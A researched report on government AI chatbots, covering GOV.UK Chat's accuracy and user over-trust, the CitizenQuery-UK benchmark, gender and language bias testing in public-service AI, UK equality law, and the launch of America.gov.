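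An incomplete answer can still do harm. Public Sector Network, which publishes for officials, points out that a reply can state the general rule correctly but omit the exception that applies to the person asking. Telling the parent "you can get help with childcare costs" would be true as a general rule but misleading if the family earned too much to qualify.

The 90% accuracy figure also has to be read alongside the 88% answer rate. If it covers only questions that got an answer, then the chatbot answered about 79% (0.88 × 0.90) of the questions within its scope accurately. New York's technology office and its auditors disagreed over the same choice of denominator. A later section covers how firmly such samples support the percentages.

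The team credits the improvement to its own data scientists and to better models from its suppliers. Both changed between trials, so the figures don't measure how much any one layer contributed. The team also reports that the chatbot beats widely used consumer assistants on questions about government. The Open Data Institute, a British nonprofit, has examined the other side of that comparison by testing general models.

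The survey results barely changed while accuracy improved. The 2025 percentages match 33 and 29 people out of 45, a sample so small that a real change could easily have gone undetected. Users may also have come to expect more of chatbots by then. As with the user ratings in New York, satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy.

The evidence on whether the chatbot saves time is mixed. Users in the pilots felt it was quick, and some thought it had saved them a phone call. DSIT found it faster and easier than browsing the website, but only about as fast and easy as GOV.UK's ordinary search. Its advantage was being able to draw on several pages at once, which is necessary to answer the question about the baby.

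In the two later pilots, people also made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful reply, equal to about 2% of the questions asked. The guardrails stopped all of them.

### Trust in the GOV.UK name

A warning about errors helps only people who believe it. After some users trusted GOV.UK Chat too much in the 2023 trial, the Government Digital Service identified three mistaken beliefs among users. Some thought an answer could be wrong only if they had asked the question badly, some thought information from GOV.UK could not be wrong, and others were confident they would spot any mistake.

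The first two beliefs would be fairly sensible about an ordinary GOV.UK page, which staff have written and checked. They don't hold for a chatbot, because the model writes new text each time. The crown logo added to the problem because users in design tests took it as a sign that the tool was trustworthy.

The team tried to correct this through the chatbot's design. They gave it its own look, with an avatar and the label "experimental". Neither a short warning on the start page nor a separate page headed "before you start" worked well enough. The team then built the warning into the conversation as a series of timed messages, which explained that the model could present false information confidently. The user had to choose between "I understand" and "tell me more".

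After this, just under 80% of research participants understood that answers could be inaccurate. That was much higher than before, though part of the rise may be because the team also reworded its question. About one in five participants still went through a carefully designed warning without taking in its main point.

The app has less room. The Government Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) describes three opening screens, which cover what the chatbot is for, the possibility of mistakes, and the use of people's data. The team also removed the avatar from the chatbot's messages to save space. The post gives no new figure for how many people understand the risk, so people outside the team can't tell whether the shorter version works as well as the one that reached 80%.

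Official publicity works against this. In July 2026, the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK app* (2026) assured readers that because answers come only from official content, "you know the information is up to date", which is close to the second of the three mistaken beliefs. Before the wider launch, the minister Ian Murray told The Times that the chatbot had been exhaustively tested and was "much more accurate than the human context", as Public Sector Network reported. The team's account of the pilots compares the chatbot with other AI assistants, not with staff in government call centres.

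In the terms of use, DSIT tells users that they are responsible for checking the accuracy of the answers, but a parent who trusts GOV.UK too much is the least likely to check.

### Opening to the public

The chatbot became available to all users of the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, and officially launched on 14 May. In the seven weeks between, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, mostly about tax, driving and benefits. The Government Digital Service reported that the chatbot performed at the same level as in the app pilot. By July people had downloaded the app more than 600,000 times, and thousands had used the chatbot. The chatbot remained optional and experimental, and the team planned to explore a version for the website.

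Outsiders soon tested it on tax, where small exceptions matter. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group, which campaigns for people who can't afford a tax adviser, found lower accuracy than the official 90%, though it used a much smaller sample and asked only about tax. In one case the chatbot opened with an apparently definite answer and only later told the user to check whether their income was over a threshold, so someone who stopped after the first line could have reached the wrong conclusion. Dan Neidle, a former tax lawyer, also called its tax answers "misleading", according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*.

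The group's example shows the limits of the links beneath each answer. The fault in the reply was the order of its sentences. It contained the necessary caution and pointed to the correct guidance, so a checker looking for missing information might well have passed it. None of the six criteria mentions order, though a human assessor might have marked the answer down.

### From answers to actions

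The team wants the chatbot to help people complete tasks as well as explain things, so it is experimenting with agents, which are AI systems that act on a user's behalf. The Government Digital Service has described three lines of work: simple transactions inside the chat, modelled on Ukraine's Diia.AI; handing users over to a department's staff or digital service; and building the chatbot into services that departments already run. In July 2026 the team was still exploring how agents could help.

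The pilots showed that some users wanted an adviser who could see their personal records, and a handover to staff would meet that need. Transactions are riskier. Today the parent reads an answer, can follow the link, and then decides whether to apply. If an agent filled in the claim, it could enter a wrong income limit on an official form before anyone had checked it.

The present safeguards are designed on the assumption that this does not happen. DSIT's public record of the system offers no route of appeal, on the grounds that the tool only summarises guidance and makes no decisions. The check after generation looks for unacceptable text, so it can miss a claim for the wrong benefit if the wording is acceptable. An agent would need a different kind of guardrail, such as a fixed rule that checks the parent's income against the legal limit, or a screen that shows the completed form and waits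 for the parent to approve it.

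## CitizenQuery-UK: measuring how well models answer questions about public services

The Government Digital Service wrote its own questions to test GOV.UK Chat, but a public body choosing between models needs a test that works on all of them. The Open Data Institute released one, CitizenQuery-UK, in February 2026. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built and reports scores for eleven models. The ranking is out of date, because the newest OpenAI model tested was ChatGPT 5.2, which GPT-6.2 Astra has since overtaken. The kinds of error found and the weaknesses of the method still matter to anyone testing such a system.

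### Questions written by a model

The team copied the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages and gave it to Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. For each page, Qwen invented several citizens and gave each an age, a region, an income and a level of digital skill. It then wrote a question each person might ask and an answer based only on that page. To make the questions sound natural, the team had the model imitate posts on public forums, mainly Reddit. After the team removed faulty entries, 22,066 question-and-answer pairs remained, covering 16 subjects such as benefits, tax and driving.

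### The models answered from memory

Each model received a question, a description of the person asking, and an instruction to give a concise answer grounded in UK government advice. The models had no search tool and were given no GOV.UK pages. Majithia and colleagues list prompts that include search results as future work.

The scores therefore measure what a model learned in training. GOV.UK Chat gives the model official text to answer from, so a model that scores poorly here could still do well in that service. Even a model that scores well would need retrieval to answer questions about benefit rates set after its training ended. The Government Digital Service reports 90% accuracy for GOV.UK Chat, but it uses a different measure, so the difference between the two figures doesn't show how much retrieval improves accuracy.

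Other tests suggest that looking things up can help chatbots answer correctly. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* describes a two-week trial in February 2026 in which researchers asked six commercial chatbots multiple-choice questions about that day's BBC news. No model could have learned the answers in training, yet the best chatbot got 95.6% right. But a search of the open web also returns old pages. The consumer group Which? found that Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews both gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024.

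### From an answer to a score

A small program first sets aside refusals. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, then splits each remaining answer into separate claims and marks a claim as supported only if the facts in the reference answer back it up.

Suppose the reference contains K facts, and the model's answer makes N claims, of which S are supported. Then

precision = S / N

recall = S / K, or 1 if S is larger than K

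score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the reference has ten facts and the answer contains twelve claims, nine of which the reference supports, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.9 and the score is 0.82. An average of 0.82 could come from answers that are all slightly flawed, or from mostly excellent answers and a few terrible ones, so it does not mean that 82% of answers were right.

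| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Refusals | Extra claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (also the judge) | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
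| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

The four ChatGPT models answered a sample of 500 questions, and the other models answered 7,355. "Extra claims" is the average number of claims beyond those in the reference.

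Every model's median is well above its mean, which suggests a minority of very low scores. A model that scored 0.95 on 85% of questions and zero on the rest would have a mean of 0.81 and a standard deviation of 0.34, close to the figures for ChatGPT 5.2. Its actual scores may be distributed differently, and some of the low ones may come from marking errors. But if its scores do follow this pattern and the marking is accurate, about one answer in seven was close to worthless, and a user would have had no obvious way to tell which.

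The published results don't break the scores down by subject, even though each question has a subject label, so a benefits office can't tell from them how well the models answered questions about benefits. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reported only that quality varied significantly, particularly on specialised or less common questions.

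Model size made little difference. The Llama model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) scored almost as well as the one with 70 billion. The Open Data Institute concluded that smaller, cheaper models often suit public bodies better, and it advised governments not to tie themselves to one supplier. The small Llama may have had an advantage because it marked its own answers, but Qwen3 32B, which did not mark its own, also outscored ChatGPT 4.1. The benchmark tested only how well models remembered pages, though, and in a service with retrieval a model mainly needs to read them correctly.

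### Few refusals and many words

The models almost never declined to answer. The program that detects refusals wrongly flags about 0.67% of proper answers, and only Kimi K2's refusal rate was clearly higher than that. GOV.UK answers every question in the set, so a perfect model would never refuse. But these models also answered the questions they got badly wrong, and the Open Data Institute argues that for questions like these, giving no advice is better than giving bad advice.

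Answers were also long. Claude 4.5 Haiku, which had the highest mean score, made nearly 17 more claims per answer than the reference. Longer answers can make the information a user needs harder to find, and they give the model more chances to be wrong. If each claim had an independent 5% chance of being false, an answer with 10 claims would be entirely correct 60% of the time, and one with 27 claims only 25% of the time.

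The team then showed the models three sample answers to copy. Six models wrote less, and five of those six scored lower. The Open Data Institute took this to mean that models become less accurate when they have to be brief. But the scoring formula alone could lower the scores of shorter answers. Say a reference has ten facts and 80% of a model's claims are supported. If the model makes 20 claims, 16 are supported, recall reaches its cap of 1 and the score is 0.89. If it makes 10 claims, 8 are supported, and recall and the score both fall to 0.8, even though the share of supported claims is the same.

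### What one wrong answer would do

Guardian's Allowance is a British benefit for people bringing up a child whose parents have died. GPT-OSS 20B, a small OpenAI model, told someone in that position that they could claim it only if they were the guardian of a child who had died, and that they could not claim it if they received other benefits for the child.

Suppose a grandmother has taken in her orphaned grandson and gets Child Benefit for him. She may notice that the first statement makes no sense. The second is also wrong, but she is more likely to believe it because it sounds like an ordinary rule against claiming twice. If she did, she would think that getting Child Benefit ruled her out of Guardian's Allowance. In fact, the government pays Guardian's Allowance on top of Child Benefit, and a claimant normally has to be entitled to Child Benefit to get it. She would not apply, and no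 official would discover the mistake.

The harm would barely affect the score, because a wrong rule on eligibility lowers it only as much as a wrong detail about the form. If the answer contained ten claims, eight of them supported, and the reference contained eight facts, the answer would score 0.89.

People would have discovered other errors sooner. Qwen3 32B's answer to a pregnant woman was that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not available. If she had applied, an official would have corrected her. Llama 3.1 8B answered that a parent needed a court order to add an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate, and someone who believed that could have paid a lawyer before discovering the mistake.

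### Weaknesses in the test

CitizenQuery-UK probably makes the task easier than it is in practice. The team prompted Qwen to write questions only about definite information, and each question came from a page that contained the answer. In the GOV.UK Chat pilot, some users phrased their questions too loosely for the system to answer, and the parent who asked what help was available needed information from several departments.

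The reference answers are a bigger problem. The scoring treats each one as a perfect statement of the official text, but a model wrote them, and three people checked only 100 of the 22,066 pairs. One published example concerns an employer, listed in the data as under 18, who can't afford to pay an employee's tax refund. The reference says the refund will usually take three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" if the employer gives bank details, which makes no sense. A model could lose marks for giving the correct times.

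A true claim also counts as unsupported if it comes from a different GOV.UK page. As with GOV.UK Chat's own accuracy checks, a model that repeats an error on the page gets full marks. Majithia and colleagues expect changes on GOV.UK to make the references outdated almost immediately, and plan regular updates.

The results also suggest that the automated judge accepted too many claims. For example, an answer with 27 claims, scored against a reference with ten facts, would get 0.54 if each fact supported one claim. That is about Claude 4.5 Haiku's average surplus of claims over facts, but Claude scored 0.87, which would require the judge to accept about 21 of the 27 claims. Some facts may support two claims, but the team's human checkers found that the claims rarely overlapped. More likely, the judge accepted statements that sounded right but weren't in the reference. The checkers reported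 only minor disagreements with the judge, but the team did not publish how often the judge accepted a false claim.

Software can mark multiple-choice questions exactly, so they don't need a judge. *Healthy LLMs?* (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025) used them alongside free-form answers in a benchmark of more than 8,000 questions that the UK Health Security Agency built from official health guidance. But picking a correct sentence is easier than writing one, and a citizen asking about Guardian's Allowance doesn't give the model a list of options to pick from.

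### Asking again the next day

Majithia and colleagues ran each test once and set the models to always choose the most likely next piece of text, so their results hide most of the variation that users would see.

Two chatbots could both score 90% on such a test and behave very differently. Suppose one always answers the same 90% of questions correctly and fails the rest, while the other has a 90% chance of answering any question correctly each time someone asks it. If both get the same questions every day for ten days, the first will answer 90% of them correctly every day, but the second will answer only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) correctly every day. Staff can find the questions that the first chatbot fails and block them or fix the source page, but the second could get any question wrong.

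In October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact released *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from a benchmark designed to catch this. The charity's staff asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and marked the answers by hand. They assessed accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, whether the information was current, balance on civic questions, and consistency. Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* calls a chatbot consistent if it gives materially the same answer over time and across different wordings of the question.

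The chatbots answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive civic topics. They were clearly inconsistent in a few cases, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer. Some presented old information as current. Several gave rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, the same mistake that Qwen3 made about the maternity grant. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate an error rate for tax or benefits, but they are enough to show that a chatbot that answers correctly once won't necessarily do so again.

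The newest models still have this problem on much easier material. In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which repeats simple questions in arithmetic, logic and reading. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reported that the top twelve models scored between 99.3% and 100% when one correct try was enough. When every try had to be correct, the highest score among them was just over 92%, from GPT-6.2 Astra. The exam has no questions about public services, so these rates don't apply to a government chatbot.

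### What a launch threshold would need

Before a public body could set a score at which to launch a service, it would have to test the service as people will use it, with its search, system prompt and guardrails in place, and retest it whenever the model changes. The questions should come from real calls and searches. Some should be so vague that the service needs to ask what the person means. Others should have no answer on any official page, so that the service needs to say so and suggest whom to contact. Specialists would need to write the reference answers, check them against the law as well as the website, and revise them when the rules change. If a model marks the answers, people should re-mark a sample and publish how often the model passed a wrong one. Testers should ask each question on different days and in different words, and count it as passed only if every reply is right.

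Evaluations should grade errors by the harm they could do. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR story about a study that did this for seven chatbots in October 2026. The researchers found that 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings. A benefits department could set one limit for minor errors and a much lower one for answers that tell an eligible person not to apply. It would have to apply both limits to each subject separately, because thousands of correct answers about driving licences could keep the overall error rate low even if answers about Guardian's Allowance were wrong.

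## Unequal answers: testing for bias by sex and by language

Tests such as CitizenQuery-UK mark each answer separately, so they can miss unequal treatment. This problem arose with the Berufsinfomat, a chatbot that Austria's public employment service, the AMS, launched on 3 January 2024 to answer questions about careers and training. The software searches the AMS's own databases, and a model from OpenAI writes the reply. Within days, users had shared replies that followed old stereotypes. Lindner, Holzleitner and Kucharowits, members of the Austrian parliament, reproduced several of these replies in *Inakzeptable Stereotypen und Bias bei der neuen AMS-KI* ("Unacceptable stereotypes and bias in the new AMS AI"), a written question to the labour minister.

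In one pair of screenshots, a man and a woman each told the chatbot that they had a child and had completed two apprenticeships, and asked which jobs it recommended. The chatbot suggested mechatronics, electrical engineering, warehouse logistics and food retail to the man, and special-needs teaching, social work with children, and massage to the woman. It also referred to her interest in people, children and communication, which she had not mentioned. It suggested fashion, photography and design to a gay man who gave no interests.

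### What the AMS asked for and what it changed

In his reply to parliament, the labour minister, Kocher (2024), listed gender and equality among the AMS's requirements for the chatbot. The reply doesn't quote the system prompt, so outsiders can't tell how far the model was instructed to follow these requirements. In December 2023 the AMS's department for women's employment tested a pilot version and asked for corrections. The AMS opened the chatbot to the public before the contractor had made all of them satisfactorily.

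Thomas Mader, who runs careers information at the AMS, said in an interview the AMS published in June 2026 that the stereotypes came from the model's general knowledge. The chatbot's designers meant it to answer mainly from AMS sources, but they could not fully prevent the model from using that knowledge. The question in the screenshots probably made this worse because it left out which apprenticeships the person had completed, so the search had little information to use.

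The AMS made its main fixes by 19 January. Staff searched about 140,000 past questions for keywords related to gender and found about 5,000 that might produce a biased answer. They used a test set of about 1,000 questions to develop an AI-based indicator that flags such questions. When it flags one, the software rewrites the question in neutral form and uses that version to search the databases. The model then receives extra instructions to avoid bias in its reply.

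Staff tested the repairs with 100 to 200 random questions from the gender set, to see whether the indicator flagged the questions it should. They ran another 100 to 200 random questions from the full collection to see whether it also flagged harmless ones. Kocher said changing the prompt alone would certainly not have been enough. He gave no figures for the replies before and after the repairs, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

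The Berufsinfomat is still running. A July 2025 entry in the OECD's policy database lists a redesign and the work on gender bias as the chatbot's only major update. Mader said staff meet every month to review negative feedback. But a woman who gets sensible suggestions about teaching won't complain, because she doesn't know the chatbot would have suggested mechatronics to a man.

### Changing one detail at a time

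The Austrian screenshots show only one reply to each person. Because a model chooses its words partly by chance, the man might have got teaching if he had asked again. The standard test for unequal treatment deals with this as follows:

1. Write a request that a real user might make, such as "I am a man with one child and two apprenticeships. Which jobs do you recommend?"
2. Copy it and change only the trait, so that "man" becomes "woman".
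3. Run both versions many times, each time in a new conversation.
4. Count something chosen in advance, such as how many replies suggest a technical trade. The people marking the replies should not know which version produced them.
5. Check whether the gap is larger than chance would explain.
6. Repeat the test with many other requests, since one wording may be unusual.

Suppose 60% of the replies to the man suggest a technical trade, and 40% of the replies to the woman do. If p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n is the number of runs of each version, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is roughly

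margin = 1.96 × √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

| Runs of each version | Man: technical trade | Woman: technical trade | Gap | Plausible range for the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 20 points | −23 to 63 points |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 20 points | 6 to 34 points |
| 1,000 | 600 | 400 | 20 points | 16 to 24 points |

Ten runs of each version can't rule out that the chatbot treats the man and the woman equally, or even favours the woman, but a hundred runs of each make chance an unlikely explanation for the difference.

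The ideal behind the test is counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and colleagues defined in 2017. Applied to a chatbot, it means that every possible answer is as likely for the person as it would be if only the trait were different:

P(answer | man's version) = P(answer | woman's version), for every answer

The test can show that two sets of answers differ, but people still have to decide whether the difference is wrong. The two people in the Berufsinfomat example had described themselves identically, and a public careers service that guesses from sex helps to preserve existing differences between men's and women's careers. That is a problem even if the suggestion could be defended as a reasonable guess because more women than men go into teaching. In other cases the answers should differ. For example, someone who asks about leave after giving birth needs different rules from the baby's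 father.

*ChatGPT advises women to ask for lower salaries, study finds* (The Next Web, July 2025) described a swap test with more obvious harm. Researchers gave five popular models user profiles with the same education, experience and job, changed only the gender, and asked what salary to aim for in a negotiation. The models consistently advised women to ask for less than men.

### Care records with the sex swapped

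Some councils use language models to summarise the long notes that social workers write about the people they assess. The most detailed test on real public records, *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) from the London School of Economics (LSE), examined whether a model would summarise the same notes differently for a man and a woman.

The notes came from a London council and described older people's care needs between 2010 and 2020. Rickman left out notes about domestic violence and notes that would make no sense with the sex changed, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy. Meta's Llama 3 corrected the spelling in the rest, then wrote a second version of each with the sex swapped. In "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman", for example, it changed "Mrs" to "Mr" and "woman" to "man". A program discarded any pair whose sentences did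 not match in number and length, which left 617 pairs.

Four models summarised both versions of every note at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries. Two of the models were from 2019 (BART and T5) and two from 2024 (Llama 3 and Google's Gemma).

Rickman used software to score how positive each summary sounded, counted health terms to see which topics the models included, and counted individual words to see how the models described those topics. Rickman rejected one of the three scoring tools because it gave the original notes different scores when only the sex changed, so it would have added its own bias.

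| Model | Gap in positive tone (women minus men) | Physical health terms, women / men | Mental health terms, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 0.009 | 6,735 / 6,734 | 1,608 / 1,704 |
| T5 | −0.010 | 5,568 / 5,640 | 1,426 / 1,379 |
| Gemma | 0.042 | 14,391 / 15,065 | 3,351 / 3,623 |
| Llama 3 | −0.006 | 13,696 / 13,618 | 2,930 / 2,912 |

The tone scores run from 0 to 1, so even Gemma's gap is small. Gemma used about 5% more physical health terms and 8% more mental health terms for men than for women. Chance could explain all the other differences in health terms in the table, and Llama 3 showed no significant difference on any measure.

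Gemma's summaries sounded more positive for women. This could disadvantage them, because councils allocate care according to need and a positive summary can make a need look smaller. Gemma described one 84-year-old man as living alone with "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility". It described a woman with the same record as "independent and able to maintain her personal care" despite her limitations. It listed another man's delirium, chest infection and Covid-19, but called these "health complications" when the same record was about a woman. The word "unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 times for women.

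Some of the differences were stylistic. Gemma often began a woman's summary with "The text describes", and used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 times for men. But in a short summary, that opening takes up space that could have gone to a diagnosis.

Invented diagnoses explain very little of the gap. Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms and found only 18 cases where a model had added a diagnosis that was not in the notes. The models' main fault was leaving information out, so a check for hallucinations would have missed most of the unequal summaries.

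Nobody has established why Gemma showed the difference and Llama 3 did not. The models were similar in size, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, but their makers used different training data and different methods to shape the models' behaviour. Either could be responsible, and the experiment could not separate them. Llama 3 had also prepared the notes, which may have given it an advantage, although it prepared the men's and women's versions in the same way. Rickman cites other work that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia text. A council therefore has to test the model it plans to use on its own kind of document.

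The experiment did not measure whether social workers who read the summaries would give women less care. An in-person assessment might correct a misleading summary, though Rickman doubts it would do so fully. The models are also old. In 2025, Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care* reported Google's response that Gemma was already in its third generation. The result may not hold for newer versions, but a new version could as easily bring the problem back as remove it.

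*Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, counted 16 studies that looked for gender bias, and 93.7% of them found it. That figure probably overstates how common the problem is, because researchers are more likely to publish a study that finds bias than one that doesn't.

### Election answers in English and Spanish

Language matters for any government chatbot that immigrants use. The Berufsinfomat's sources are in German, but by May 2024 people had used it in about 80 languages, and 13% of its 210,000 questions were not in German, according to Nemeth and Steiner (2024), in *Erfahrungen aus dem AMSÖ-Workshop „KI in der Bildungs- und Berufsberatung“*.

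The best recent evidence on language concerns general chatbots, not government ones. In June 2026 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a nonprofit that studies disinformation and extremism, tested six chatbots that could search the web (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). It wrote 20 questions about voting for each of ten US states and asked each chatbot all of them in English and Spanish, which gave 2,400 responses. Fifteen of each state's questions were practical, such as whether someone can vote by mail. The other five contained a misleading claim, for example about election fraud.

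For the practical questions, seven analysts compared the replies with answers the team had checked against official sources. They rated 71% of the English replies and 55% of the Spanish ones accurate and complete.

| Chatbot model | Accurate and complete in English | Fall in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | more than 20 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 10 points |
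| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 14 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 24 points |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61% | 23 points |

About two-thirds of the fall came from answers that were accurate but left out something a voter needed, such as a deadline or the accepted forms of identification. The share of outdated or false answers also rose, from 12% to 18%. Some Spanish answers contained literal translations that confused polling places with county election offices. The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so comparing their length would not have revealed the gap.

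Part of the cause may be that a chatbot sometimes answers without searching. When a chatbot cited no sources for a practical question, which probably meant that it had not searched, only a third of its answers were complete, and fewer than one in ten were complete in Spanish. A government operator could reduce this problem by making the system search before every answer.

The gap nearly disappeared for questions containing misleading claims, which the chatbots rejected in 91% of English replies and 89% of Spanish ones. An election office that tested only such questions would have concluded that Spanish speakers were getting equal service.

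Each question ran only once in each language, so the results for single models are less certain than the average. By the formula above, GPT-5.5's fall of 7 points has a margin of about 8 points, so chance might explain it. The overall fall of 16 points is far too large to be due to chance. The team also chose states that had recently changed their rules, where mistakes are more likely.

A test that compares languages is less exact than one that swaps "man" for "woman", because two languages never match word for word. In the published lists, the English question about postal voting in Michigan also asks whether voters must request a ballot before every election, but the Spanish version does not. One mismatch can't account for the overall gap, but it shows why bilingual staff should check each pair of questions before a test.

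The pattern also predates these models. Fortune (2024) reported that in a test before the 2024 US election, more than half of the Spanish answers contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones. The two tests used different questions and standards, so they don't show whether the gap has narrowed.

### What each remedy misses

The easiest remedy is to instruct the model in the system prompt to treat everyone equally, but the AMS found this insufficient. Such an instruction can also go too far, because a model told to ignore sex may leave out maternity rights when a pregnant woman asks about work.

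An operator can add balanced examples to the prompt, such as a woman who gets advice about electrical work and a man who gets advice about nursing. These may help with the traits and subjects they cover, but examples about sex and careers don't ensure that the model will be unbiased when a user has a Turkish name or asks about housing.

Removing the trait before the question reaches the model goes further, and the AMS adopted a version of this, but other details can reveal the same trait. *Implicit bias in LLMs* reports on 2,400 conversations in which people asked GPT-4 for financial advice. The prompts implied the person's sex only through a profession that people associate with men or women. When the profession implied a woman, the advice was less risky, simpler and more patronising. Sex is even harder to hide in German, because most job titles have a masculine and a feminine form. A filter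 that deleted every clue would also delete the work history that a careers adviser needs.

For language, the equivalent is to translate the question into the main language, write the answer in that language and translate the answer back. Every user's answer would then start from the same search, but a mistranslation could still send a voter to the wrong office.

The last option is to check the output. A guardrail that reads one answer at a time can catch an insult or an openly sexist remark, but it can't detect the kind of difference that the AMS and Rickman found. "You could consider teaching, social work or massage" is good advice for many people. The bias in the worked example is visible only across many replies, where 60% of the men's and 40% of the women's suggest a technical trade. "Health complications" is also accurate. A checker with the original notes could see that the summary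 omits delirium, but every summary omits something, and the checker would need the man's version to see that the model would have mentioned delirium for a man.

The system could write a second answer with the trait swapped and compare the two before replying. This would at least double the work, and random variation would cause frequent false alarms. If both versions had a 50% chance of suggesting a technical trade, the two answers would disagree half the time even without any bias.

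Operators therefore have to look for unequal treatment in large batches of answers, before launch and after every change of model or prompt. Past conversations are of limited use for this, because a service that protects privacy often doesn't know who asked. When the AMS searched its 140,000 questions for gender keywords, only about 5,000, or 3.6%, contained one.

### The legal duty to check

In Britain, a public body that never tests its AI system for bias may be breaking the law. Section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, the public sector equality duty, requires public authorities to have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity. The duty covers sex, race, disability and several other characteristics. It governs how an authority makes decisions and doesn't guarantee equal results.

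The Court of Appeal applied the duty to software in 2020, when Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over its use of live facial recognition. The court had no clear evidence that the software was biased by race or sex, but the police still lost on this point because they had not taken reasonable steps to find out. The manufacturer had kept details of its system confidential, but the court held that this did not release the police from their own duty.

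The same reasoning would probably apply to a department that buys a model from a private company. It can't inspect the training data, but it can run a trait-swap test, which needs only the model's replies. De la Fuente and colleagues paid on average between $0.017 and $0.175 per practical answer for the five models they reached through developers' interfaces. At that rate, a thousand runs of each of two versions would cost between $34 and $350, not counting the time to mark the replies. Rickman's code is also public. In an LSE press release, Rickman called for rigorous bias testing and legal oversight of all such systems. According to Lepone (2025), more than half of England's local authorities use large language models in social work.

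Language is not a protected characteristic in the Act, but race is, and the Act defines race to include nationality and ethnic or national origins. If a chatbot gave Polish speakers less complete answers about benefits, they could argue that this was indirect discrimination, and the department would have to justify it. To argue this, they would need to know that the answers differed, but someone who asks in Polish sees only the Polish answer, so evidence of the difference will usually exist only if the department has looked for it.

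## America.gov: when a government's chatbot contradicts the government

The team behind GOV.UK Chat checks the chatbot's answers against official pages and treats those pages as correct. America.gov, the US federal chatbot, relies on official pages in the same way. On its first day, those pages contradicted the president who launched it.

President Donald Trump opened America.gov at an event in Washington on 29 September 2026. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House's National Design Studio built the site and that the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles federal property and purchasing, runs it. It uses two models, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026) quotes the site's claim to turn "29,000 websites into one". *The US government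 now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) gives the figure as more than 29,000 official "sources", which could mean something narrower. Users can type a question, speak it or upload a PDF, and the reply links to the official pages it draws on.

At the same event, Trump signed an executive order setting up the site and directing federal agencies to connect their services to it. For now, the chatbot only gives information.

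### The first two days

Associated Press reporters tried the site that morning and described its answers in *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026), published by ABC News. The chatbot replied that official sources showed no widespread fraud that changed the 2020 result, that the Constitution lets no one be elected president more than twice, and that recent warming comes largely from human emissions. Trump has said that the 2020 election was stolen, talked about a third term and called climate change a hoax.

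Daniel Dale, CNN's fact-checker, collected more examples, which Raw Story's *Trump chatbot reprogrammed to stop contradicting his lies* (2026) summarised. The chatbot gave the certified 2020 result, 306 electoral votes for Joe Biden and 232 for Trump. It found nothing in official data to support Trump's claim of $21 trillion in investment. For *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies*, Legum (2026) asked it about Trump's claim that tens of thousands of farms and ranches went bankrupt under Biden. The chatbot cited 139 bankruptcies in 2023 under Chapter 12, which was written for family farmers. That figure covers one year and one kind of bankruptcy, but four years at a similar rate would still fall far short of tens of thousands.

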